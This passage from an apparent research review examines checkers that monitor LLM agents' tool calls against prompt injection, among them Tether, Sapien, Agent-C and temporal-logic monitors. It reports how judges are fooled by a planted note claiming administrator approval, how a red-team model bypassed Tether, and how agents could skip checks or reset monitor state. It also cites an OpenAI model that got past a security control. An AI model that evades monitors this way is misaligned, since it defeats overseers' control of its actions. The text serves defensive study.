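| Auto mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The judge's verdicts could also change when it reviewed the same run again. Even when given the policy, it sometimes allowed connections to sites the policy did not list.

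The perfect score for the rules has several caveats. The comparison included only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The researchers were evaluating their own system and had refined the policy on runs from the same two collections, so its rate of false alarms might be higher on new tasks. Tether also had more information than auto mode. It observed what a command did in the disposable copy, while auto mode read only the command and so could not detect an attack inside a script. Part of the difference therefore comes from better observation, which might help a judge too. On the larger collection, the judge with the policy missed 2 of 145 harmful runs and blocked 1.7 percent of the harmless ones, while Tether blocked 5.0 percent of the harmless ones.

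Sistla and colleagues also estimate that 28 percent of the runs in one collection and 22 percent in the other require someone or something to interpret the content. For example, rules about where data may go won't catch a malicious change to a file that the agent is supposed to edit, because the change doesn't break them.

Judges can use context well. Ray gave three models 123 pairs of proposed tool calls. The action and the instruction were identical within each pair, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, which made the second call unauthorised. A judge that ignored the source would rate the unauthorised call as riskier half the time. The smallest model did no better than that, while the largest, with 7 billion parameters, rated it as riskier in 97 percent of pairs.

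These judges can also be manipulated. In another test, Ray added a 16-token note to harmful requests, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. The note raised the share of harmful requests missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges. It would not have affected a rule that searches the path for an approval step, because a sentence claiming approval is not such a step.

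The company therefore has reason to use both, with rules for anything the path records as a fact and a judge for everything else. The judge should be able to stop a step that the rules allow, but not to permit one that they forbid, so that an attacker who deceives the judge still can't get a forbidden step through. Using both produces more false alarms, since each checker adds its own. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate is a burden. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a checker with Tether's results would catch that run and also stop about 47 harmless ones.

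### When the checker fails or the agent goes around it

A checker can crash or become too slow to answer. The harness then has to either stop all agents or let them continue unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default where the law requires the company to guarantee compliance. With that default, no agent can work while the checker is down, so a company would need a spare checker and a time limit after which an unanswered request counts as refused. An attacker who takes control of the checker could also make it approve forbidden steps, so it is worth protecting as carefully as the data.

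A checker cannot stop steps that never reach it. If the model decides whether to call the checker, it can skip the call, so the harness has to make the call every time. Schneider adds that the program must not be able to alter the monitor's stored state. An agent that could reset the highest sensitivity to 0 would get its email through without breaking any rule. Qin and colleagues prove that no action can bypass their checker, but they assume that the checker controls the only route to execution. For an agent that can run code, this is the hardest requirement to meet, because a program may be able to contact a server without using the company's email tool.

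Testing can reveal such gaps. Sistla and colleagues instructed another model to get around Tether, and it succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version. The researchers fixed the faults, which included kinds of file access that the tracing had missed, and by the third version the success rate was zero. The test covered ten tasks and only actions that the researchers say Tether handles, so it doesn't show how well Tether would work on other tasks or actions.

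Kaptein and colleagues assume that today's agents do not plan around the checker, for instance by splitting a forbidden action into steps that each score below the threshold. They call this assumption fragile, and the OpenAI model that took a series of steps to get past a security control is a later reason to doubt it. A fixed limit on each step would not detect such a plan, so the policy has to describe the sequence itself and cover every way of carrying it out. As Schneider points out, a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has identified every operation that can read a file or send a message.

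## How can a policy spell out which sequences of steps are permitted?

Most of the policies so far state what must not happen and allow everything else, including any way of sending a message that the policy's author overlooked. A policy can instead describe the sequences of steps that would carry out the task, and the checker refuses anything else. This blocks messaging tools that the author overlooked, but it also blocks useful steps that the author didn't anticipate.

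In Sapien, a checker from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Tiffany and colleagues write each policy as a pattern over tool calls, leaving out the model calls between them. The checker allows a proposed call if adding it to the calls made so far produces a permitted sequence or the beginning of one.

Like the monitors in the previous section, Sapien can't ensure that the agent finishes the task, because the agent can follow a planted instruction to give up without making a forbidden call.

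### Order, choice, repetition and interleaving

The patterns are *regular expressions*, a notation programmers normally use to search text for particular strings of letters. Sapien uses them to describe sequences of tool calls.

| Pattern | What it permits |
|---|---|
| read_inbox . send_email | Read the inbox, then send one email |
| read_inbox + read_calendar | Read one or the other |
| search_web* | Search the web any number of times, or not at all |
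| (read_inbox . send_email) ∥ (search_web . post_msg) | Do both pairs, mixing their steps freely but keeping the order within each pair |

The last operator, *shuffle*, is included because agents often have several independent jobs and may switch between them. Without it, the policy would have to list every possible order of the steps as a separate choice. Two jobs of two steps each can interleave in 6 ways, and two jobs of five steps each in 252.

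For the quarterly report, a pattern could let the agent query the customer database, the finance system and the web in any order, and then send one email. To allow runs that use last quarter's published results instead of the finance system, the pattern would need to include a choice between the two. Whoever writes the pattern has to foresee such alternatives, but not every sequence they can produce.

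### Conditions on what the agent has learned

If a pattern for the request "Pay my Acme invoice" specifies only the order of tools, such as "read the invoice list, then pay", the agent could pay anyone any amount after reading the list. Sapien's patterns can therefore restrict the inputs of each call, either to a fixed value or with a *predicate*, a short piece of Python code that accepts or rejects the proposed value. A pattern can also store an earlier call and its output under a name, so that a predicate can refer to them later.

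The policy for the Acme request requires the agent to read the invoice list, sets the vendor to Acme, and checks the amount against the stored list. Suppose the list shows 1,200 euros owed to Acme and 900 to another supplier, Birch.

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Acme 1,200 euros before reading the list | Refused | The list has to come first |
| Read the invoice list | Allowed | It is the first step of the pattern |
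| Pay Birch 900 euros | Refused | The vendor must be Acme |
| Pay Acme 5,000 euros | Refused | No invoice on the list has this amount |
| Pay Acme 1,200 euros | Allowed | Order, vendor and amount all match |
| Pay Acme 1,200 euros again | Refused | The pattern contains only one payment |

An allow-list that included the payment tool would have let all of these calls through. If the predicate only checked that the amount appeared somewhere on the invoice list, however, the agent could pay Acme the 900 euros owed to Birch. The check also relies on the list being genuine. An attacker who cannot change a condition may still be able to change the data it uses, and could get a false Acme invoice paid by adding it to the system.

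A pattern can also store repeated calls. If the agent may read any number of emails and then forward one, the checker keeps a list of every email the agent has read. A predicate can then require the forwarded email to be on that list and to come from Acme, whatever order the agent read them in.

### Tasks that the request only points to

The request "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob" doesn't specify which tools the agent will need. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), the design that Sapien builds on, describes this as a fundamental limitation of its own system and gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. A policy written before anyone has opened the email or the web page must either allow every tool or risk refusing one that the task needs.

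Sapien leaves a gap in the pattern, marked *defer*. The initial policy for the TODO list lets the agent fetch only that one page. The agent then has to call a "resolve" action, which passes the page's text to the model that writes policies. That model writes a new pattern, and Sapien inserts it into the gap. In the paper's example, the page asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to email Alice a summary of a file called notes.md. The new pattern lets the agent interleave the two jobs but permits only one forward and one email, both to fixed recipients.

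This gives whoever wrote the page influence over the policy. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user chose to delegate the task to the page, and that an attacker who can edit someone's TODO list can just add a harmful task to it. Their argument is reasonable for a list that only the user can edit. It is less convincing for a shared document or a notice from a stranger, because a user who tells an agent to follow the instructions in a notice may not expect them to include a bank transfer.

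*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves this decision to the user. In the system it describes, each online service works out from the user's request which call it should receive. If the request is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance and the balance is 400 dollars, the bank accepts a payment of 100 dollars but asks the user to approve one of 101. The service also asks for approval when an input comes from a file that the request only mentions, because it can't predict the input's value. The user stays in control but has to answer more questions, and the earlier evidence from Claude Code suggests that people stop reading such questions closely when there are many. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system accepted all 100 harmless tasks and stopped all 634 altered calls, but the researchers assumed that every request was unambiguous.

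Many requests are vague, and Sapien responds to a vague request with a broad policy. "Handle my inbox" permits many actions. If two people called Bob have written, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, even if one is an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user which Bob was meant. The manager's request to "prepare the quarterly report and send it out" is also vague because it names no recipient. The request doesn't include the auditor's address, so a model that sees only the request has to leave the recipient open or find some rule for choosing one from the data.

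### Narrow questions for a model

Code can check that an email goes to Alice, but not whether it faithfully summarises notes.md. For such cases, a predicate can send a yes-or-no question to a language model. This model is given only the file and the proposed email, so an attacker has less text in which to hide an instruction than with a judge that reads the whole path and looks for anything suspicious.

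An instruction hidden in notes.md could still mislead the model. The agent could then send Alice a false summary, but it could not write to anyone else or send a second email, because ordinary code enforces those limits. The model's answer can only restrict what the rest of the pattern permits, as the previous section recommended for judges.

### Why the checker tracks values as well as position

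To apply a pattern during a run, Sapien turns it into a *nondeterministic finite automaton*, a set of positions connected by arrows. Each arrow stands for a tool call with its conditions. When the agent makes a call, the checker follows each matching arrow to the next position. The automaton is called nondeterministic because one call may match several arrows.

Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and reply to a question from Bob. For each job, the agent first searches the inbox and then acts on a message it found. The policy doesn't specify the search words, because the agent might look for the invoice under "Acme" or "invoice". So when the agent makes its first search, the checker can't determine which job it is for. In the table, A and B stand for the results of the two searches.

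| Call | Possibilities the checker keeps |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob", with result A | A is for the invoice, or A is for the reply |
| Search for "Acme", with result B | A is for the invoice and B for the reply, or the reverse |
| Forward message 9, the Acme invoice | B is for the invoice and A for the reply |
| Reply to message 7, Bob's question | The same, with both jobs finished |

After the second search, both possibilities are at the same position in the automaton, with each job's search done and its action still to come. They differ only in which result belongs to which job. A checker that recorded only the position could not determine which result to test the forwarded message against. A checker that had assigned the first search to the invoice would now refuse the correct message, because it is not in result A. Sapien keeps both possibilities until the agent forwards a message,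 which rules one out. After that, the reply must be to a message from result A.

Each possibility pairs a position with a set of stored values, and the paper calls this pair a *configuration*. The current configurations are Sapien's version of the state summary from the previous section. This summary can become large. If a pattern lets the agent read any number of emails and a later predicate refers to them, the summary has to include them all. Shuffle also multiplies the number of positions. Each job in the example has three positions, so the two jobs together have nine, and ten such jobs would have 59,049.

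The checker doesn't look ahead to see whether the agent can meet later conditions. It lets the agent read the invoice list, and if the list contains nothing from Acme, it then refuses every payment.

### Who writes the policy

In Sapien, a language model writes the pattern and its Python code before the agent starts, since few users would write them just to have an agent pay an invoice. The model receives the user's request and the tool documentation, but no emails, web pages or files, so an attacker who controls such material cannot influence the initial policy. The model first drafts a policy with an explanation, then checks the draft for common faults, such as invalid syntax or a missing tool for reading data. Sapien gives the finished policy to the agent. If the checker refuses a call, it returns the condition that failed, and the agent can try again.

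Tsai and Bagdasarian also let their policy writer see user data that a developer had chosen to trust, such as file names and email addresses. A policy could then restrict email to a colleague's exact address, but each added item could carry a planted instruction. In their early trial on 20 tasks, an agent completed 12 on average with such policies and 14 without any policy. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud now uses this earlier design in its platform for companies' agents.

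The policy writer can make mistakes even when attackers can't reach it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined rules that a model wrote in a single attempt in Rego, a language for access rules. Of the rules meant to forbid something, 62.5 percent were wrong, for example because they contained no active prohibition. Of the rules that depended on who owned a file or record, 60 percent left out the ownership condition. A missing prohibition matters less in Sapien, which refuses whatever the pattern doesn't permit. A missing condition would do as much harm in Sapien as in Rego, although Sapien's second check may catch some of these errors.

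The same request can also produce different policies. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested AC4A, another defence in which a model writes a policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. When they generated the policies again from identical inputs, the old and new policies led to the same decision on only 91 to 93 percent of the proposed calls. A company that wants to explain a refusal later therefore has to store the policy that was in force, because it can't count on generating the same one again.

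### How much useful work the policies cost

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with an agent that had no policy and one with an allow-list that a model wrote separately for each task. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model controlled the agent and wrote the policy.

The researchers used two collections of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software, most of which take an agent no more than five turns. Toolathlon has 108 tasks that take dozens of turns and involve 32 applications with more than 600 tools. To save money, they tested only Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 108 and the other models on a random 20.

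On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. With the allow-list, they completed up to two fewer. On all of Toolathlon, the success rate with Sapien was within 4 percent of the rate without a policy. On the 20 selected tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

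The allow-list did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon, even though its rules are simpler. A model writing an allow-list has to decide at the start whether to permit each tool for all uses, and it often left out risky ones. In an AgentDojo task based on an emailed TODO list, it left out the email tool because email could leak data, and the agent failed because one item required a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the list, then permitted an email only to the person who had sent it.

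Sapien blocked useful work mostly because its policy writer had guessed wrongly about data it was not allowed to see. One predicate checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had given, but the database listed "London Luxury". In another task, a model answering one of the narrow questions rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's software had stored the order as a one-time payment. Other policies left out a tool the agent needed for reading.

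Agents recovered from refusals much more easily on Toolathlon's long tasks than on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84 percent of refused calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, the checker refused only 54 calls in 388 runs, but agents followed up with an allowed call after just 17 of those refusals, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. Most of these refusals blocked the step that completed the task, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to do it.

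### How many attacks the policies rule out

Tests of agent security usually plant instructions in the agent's data and count how often the attack succeeds. The result depends on the model's own resistance as well as on the checker, so an agent without a checker can look safe. In Ray's trial, described in the previous section, only 45 of 949 runs without a checker ended in a successful attack.

Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker had already taken over the agent and could make it propose any call. They checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Each attack case combined a user's task with an attacker's goal. For AgentDojo, they paired every task with every goal from the same group of applications, which gave 949 cases. The benchmark's first version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), had 629. Toolathlon has no attackers,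 so they wrote 212 cases for it. In one, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a "strong hire".

They counted an attack as blocked if the policy excluded a tool it needed, and as successful if the policy permitted the benchmark's own version of it. For the rest, they gave the policy to another model, had it search for a permitted attack, and judged unresolved cases by hand. They assumed that the attacker would get the answer it wanted to every narrow question put to a model, and that a gap filled from text the attacker controlled would permit everything. By this standard, an agent without a policy stops no attacks.

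| Tasks | Model | Ruled out by allow-list | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 cases | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 cases | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 cases | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 77.5% |
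| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 22.5% | 85.0% |

The allow-list did well on AgentDojo because many attacks there need a tool that the user's task does not. On Toolathlon, the researchers chose goals that an attacker could reach with the task's own tools, which an allow-list has to permit. The differences between models on the smaller set are uncertain because each case counts for 2.5 percentage points.

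In *Ajar*, Sharma and colleagues support the AgentDojo figures for allow-lists. They built an allow-list from the exact tools that each task requires, which ruled out about 84 percent of attacks and left 99 of 609 open. In one example, an agent has to raise a scheduled rent payment to 1,200, while the attacker wants it to redirect a different scheduled payment. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of tool names cannot permit one and forbid the other.

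It is less clear how much of Sapien's advantage comes from reading the path. Sapien also checks the inputs of each call, and some of those checks, such as requiring a fixed vendor or file name, need no history. Tiffany and colleagues did not test a policy with fixed conditions on inputs but no memory of earlier steps, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects. Sharma and colleagues also tried a policy that fixed both the tools and their exact inputs, taken from the benchmark's solutions. This policy ignored the order of steps, yet left only one of the 609 attacks open. But nobody could write it for a real task, because the right inputs often appear only in the results of earlier calls.

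*Ajar* contains more direct evidence that these results matter. It also tests Progent, a defence in which a model writes conditions on tools and their inputs and updates them as results arrive. Sharma and colleagues measured the share of unneeded calls that Progent allowed, giving more weight to harmful ones. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the conditions, the share was 10 percent with updates and 16 percent without them, while Progent allowed about as many necessary calls either way. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the share was 13 percent with updates and 16 percent without. Information from earlier steps therefore made the policy tighter without blocking more useful work, though the experiment did not test Sapien's patterns.

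### The attacks that remain

On both collections, more than four in five of the attacks that Sapien left open depended on the meaning of a text. Usually the agent could write to the right file or person, but with false contents. Some of these attacks might fail in practice, because the model that answers the narrow questions would sometimes detect them. On AgentDojo, 36 percent of the successful attacks had the same goal, which required only that the agent output a certain sentence. The agent can do this in its final reply to the user, which Sapien never checks because it is not a tool call.

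Another 16 percent of the open attacks on AgentDojo used reading tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted so that the agent can explore. For example, the attacker may only want the agent to visit a certain web address. On Toolathlon, 16 percent succeeded because the policy was looser than it could have been. Often it limited the agent to writing in a particular folder or code repository, but not to a particular file.

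These percentages depend on the initial policy being faithful to the request, which the researchers assumed. They also evaluated their own system and wrote the attackers' goals for Toolathlon. Their search for permitted attacks could have missed some, so the analysis does not prove the remaining cases safe.

### The time it takes

The main drawback is the time needed to write the policy. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on Toolathlon, this took 148 seconds per task on average, compared with 28 for an allow-list. The whole task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with the allow-list and 548 with no policy. Agents using Sapien made up some of the time with about 20 percent fewer model calls on the tasks they also completed without a policy. Tiffany and colleagues think seeing the pattern helped the agents stay on course.

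On the short AgentDojo tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time. Depending on the model, the average task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds with no policy. Filling a gap during a run added another 74 to 196 seconds. Checking a call with ordinary code took less than a millisecond, so almost all of the delay comes from the models that write policies and answer questions.

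### What the request does not cover

Sapien has the same problem with generated code as other checks on steps, so it works best with tools that do one thing. For the tests on Toolathlon, the researchers therefore switched off the general Python tool for all agents and had Sapien specify which terminal commands were permitted. A coding agent that has to run its own programs would also need a sandbox or something like Tether. Sapien does not try to prevent a hijacked agent from passing on information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

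A policy derived from the request also omits the company's rules. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two with a company that caps an agent's payments at 500 dollars. If a user asks the agent to pay 100 dollars, the cap does not entitle it to pay 499. Conversely, if the manager asks the agent to email the unreleased figures to a customer, Sapien will write a policy that permits the email, because it takes the user's request as given. The company's rule that such figures need approval applies to every task, so a checker has to enforce it in addition to the pattern for the current task.

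## How can a policy require that something happened earlier?

The company's rule about unreleased figures lets the agent search, read and draft in any order, provided an approval comes before the email. *Temporal logic* can express this more directly than a list of every permitted sequence. It extends ordinary logic with a few symbols for order in time, such as "always", "at some earlier point" and "since".

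### Which approval counts

Take the rule that an approval must come before every deletion. In temporal logic it reads

□ (delete → ◆ approve)

The square means "at every step of the run", the arrow means "if ... then", and the diamond means "at this step or an earlier one". To apply the rule, a checker only has to remember whether the path contains an approval.

This version is too weak. Suppose the manager approves the deletion of an old draft of the quarterly report on Monday at 9:00. From then on, the rule also lets the agent delete the customer list, because the path contains an approval. The rule has to connect the approval to the object:

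□ ∀x (delete(x) → ◆ approve(x))

The new symbol, ∀x, means "for every object x". The manager's approval now covers only the draft, but it never expires. By Wednesday, a colleague may have saved new work under the draft's file name, and the manager never agreed to delete that. A time limit on the diamond solves this:

□ ∀x (delete(x) → ◆[0, 24 hours] approve(x))

The table applies the three versions to four deletions that the agent might propose.

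| Proposed deletion | Any approval | Approval of this object | Approval of this object within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft, Monday 8:00 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| The customer list, Monday 10:00 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| The draft, Monday 11:00 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The file with the draft's name, Wednesday 11:00 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

Each version needs a slightly larger state summary. For the rule about objects, the checker has to keep a list of everything the manager has approved. For the rule with the time limit, it has to keep the time of the latest approval for each object, which it can discard after 24 hours.

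If the manager withdraws the approval at 9:30, even the strictest version is still satisfied, because an approval did happen earlier. The operator "since" can express that nobody has withdrawn the approval since the manager gave it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this operator for an agent that controls a building. The agent may set a zone's temperature above 28 degrees only if maintenance has started and has not ended since. For payments, the paper recommends that an approval cover the exact payee and amount. Otherwise, permission to pay a supplier 40 euros would also cover a payment of 40,000.

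*Metric first-order temporal logic* is a notation that has both variables such as x (hence "first-order") and time limits (hence "metric"). All the rules above depend only on what has already happened, so a checker can decide them as soon as the agent proposes a step. A rule that requires something to happen later is subject to the limits Schneider described.

Kekatos and colleagues tested time limits on short logs that they wrote themselves, because the recorded runs they had collected contain no clock times. In one log, a user consents to an export at hour 0 and again at hour 50. With a 24-hour limit, the monitor accepted exports at hours 12 and 60 and flagged one at hour 48. This confirms that the notation and software work as intended, but it doesn't show how often outdated approvals lead to harm in practice.

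### Five general rules on recorded runs

To see how well such rules detect attacks, Kekatos and colleagues applied them to runs that other researchers had recorded. No agent ran during the study. Each of their five rules requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a setting or operating a device

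A program sorted the tool calls into these kinds by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names, and it recognised approvals in the same way.

Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, where GPT-4o had worked without any defence. The researchers also used STAC, a collection of 483 attacks whose tool calls each look harmless alone, and R-Judge, which contains agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

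| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

For STAC, the researchers ran an unmodified version of MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic. MonPoly and two other monitors flagged the same 347 attacks as the researchers' own code. This agreement makes a programming error unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the rules are good.

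In one STAC run, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes an entry. The sorting program drops the first two calls and the inputs of the other two, so the monitor receives only an approval followed by a deletion. It raises no alarm, which counts as a miss because every run in STAC is an attack. Its input doesn't show which entry the confirmation concerned or whether a person gave it. The first formula above has the same weakness, because it accepts any approval in the path.

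A mistake in an early version of the word list had a similar effect. The list treated any tool name containing "ack", meant to match "acknowledge", as an approval. The name "invite_user_to_slack" also contains "ack", so each call to that tool stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run. After the researchers corrected this and one similar error, detection on AgentDojo's Slack tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.9 percent.

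### Why the rules only recognised risky actions

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, because each begins with a single message from the user and the agent then works alone. The condition "unless an approval came earlier" is therefore never met, and the rules flag every action of a risky kind. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

On the banking tasks, the general rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of harmless runs, because a banking agent's job is to move money. On the travel tasks, where agents rarely pay or send anything, the rules flagged 16.5 percent of attacks and 11.1 percent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help people choose which runs to review, but are too imprecise for blocking.

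The 29.3 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the false alarms a company would see if its managers approved actions and its harness recorded the approvals. The same rules could produce far fewer false alarms then, though the study can't show how many.

### Known payees and recipients

A rule can also require earlier events other than an approval. For example, in two AgentDojo banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier whose account number also appears in the past transactions. In the attack, the account number appears only in the text of an email that asks for payment. Both runs use the same tools in the same order, so a rule has to compare the payee with the results of earlier steps to tell them apart.

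Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. A similar rule for office tasks flags an email only if the recipient has never appeared in a contact field, such as the participant list of a calendar entry. The table compares each with the general rule for the same kind of action.

| Tasks | What the rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
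|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Banking | Payments to unknown payees | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Office | Anything sent out without approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Office | Emails to unknown recipients | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

The number of harmless runs is small, but false alarms also fell in runs with other models. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms over 700 harmless banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 over 1,376 office runs. Neither rule could have added any, since each flags only a subset of what the general rule flags.

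These rules flag somewhat fewer of the successful attacks than the general rule does, because in some of those runs the general rule had flagged only payments or emails to known parties. They still flag a legitimate first payment to a new supplier. A company could ask for approval only in those cases, so the manager wouldn't have to approve every routine payment. The rules also depend on genuine records, and Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line could make an attacker's account look familiar.

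### How early the warning comes

The researchers also checked when the five general rules first raised an alarm in the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks.

| First alarm | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% |
| At that call | 17.7% |
| Never | 29.9% |

A checker that holds each step before it runs can still stop a harmful call if the alarm comes at that call, but a review of logs would be too late. Early alarms came a median of one tool call before the harm. Some may have been accidental, since the rules flag any payment or message, even one the user asked for. On STAC, where the harm is concentrated in the last step, only 11.8 percent of the attacks set off an alarm before that step.

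A replay can show that a checker would have refused a call, but not how the agent would have reacted. A false alarm in a replay therefore does not always mean the task would have failed, since a live agent might have recovered. Finding out requires running the checker while the agent works.

### Making the model choose again

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a checker with rules of the form "before this call, that call must have happened". One rule, for an online shop, says that before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email address, and that customer must own the order. This prevents someone who has identified themselves as one customer from reading another customer's order. A rule can also use facts from the shop's database that are missing from the path. For example, a refund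 must go to the original payment method or to a gift card, so Agent-C looks up how the customer paid.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the path and passes the path and the rules to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver checks whether any continuation of the run would satisfy every rule. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open model, Agent-C can return to the point where the model began to write the tool's name. With a hosted model such as GPT-5, it has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C puts an error message into the context.

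Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. They used 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. With Agent-C, every run complied with the rules. The table shows compliance without Agent-C, and how many tasks the agents completed while following the rules.

| Tasks | Model | Compliant runs without Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
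|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

For each business, the researchers also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as the details of another person's order. Without a checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29 percent of these tasks at the shop and 12 percent at the airline. With Agent-C, no model did so in any of the tasks.

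Perfect compliance largely follows from the design, because Agent-C refuses any call that breaks the rules its developers have encoded. It doesn't show that those rules cover everything in the shop's handbook. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, but a task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so an agent that used to finish by breaking a rule could raise the score by finishing properly. Sonnet had broken a rule in 30 percent of its airline runs, yet making it comply raised the share of completed tasks by only 1.5 points, which suggests that finishing within the rules is difficult.

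Approvals are a weak point in the test. τ-bench has no tool for recording them, so Kamath and colleagues added one named "action_confirmed", whose only effect is to add the customer's approval to the path. The agent calls this tool itself, so a rule that requires it relies on the model to call it only when the customer has agreed. Having the harness record the customer's answer would be safer.

Checking also takes time. With Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it.

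### Warning, stopping and training

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same rules to compare letting an agent continue after a refusal with ending its run. The tasks are artificial, with tools that have names like "tool_a" and do simple arithmetic. The model has to call them in a prescribed order, with loops and branches, and the longest tasks need 50 calls. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is the weighted share of rules it satisfies, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine runs in ten had no violations.

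In the "block-and-warn" setting, the checker refuses a forbidden call and sends a warning, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. In the "soft-block" setting, the checker ends the run after the agent breaks the same rule three times. Each average in the table comes from 360 runs.

| Model | No checker | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
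| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, and agents rarely insisted on a refused call. Ending the run left three models with lower scores than they had without a checker, because a run that stops early never reaches the steps that other rules require. With warnings, the share of correct answers rose by only about 2 points on average.

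Correct answers are also a poor sign of compliance, so a company that judges its agents by results alone may prefer one that more often ignores the procedure. Without a checker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 percent of runs but had a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B was right in only 43 percent but scored 0.874.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. The reward was half compliance, a quarter correct answers and a quarter similarity to a reference solution. On the full set of tasks, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13 to 57 percent, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9. On kinds of procedure that were not in the training data, correct answers rose from 8 to 46 percent. Because the reward had three parts, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the compliance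 score. The trained model still breaks rules, so the checker is still needed, though training can reduce the number of refusals.

### Telling the agent what to do instead

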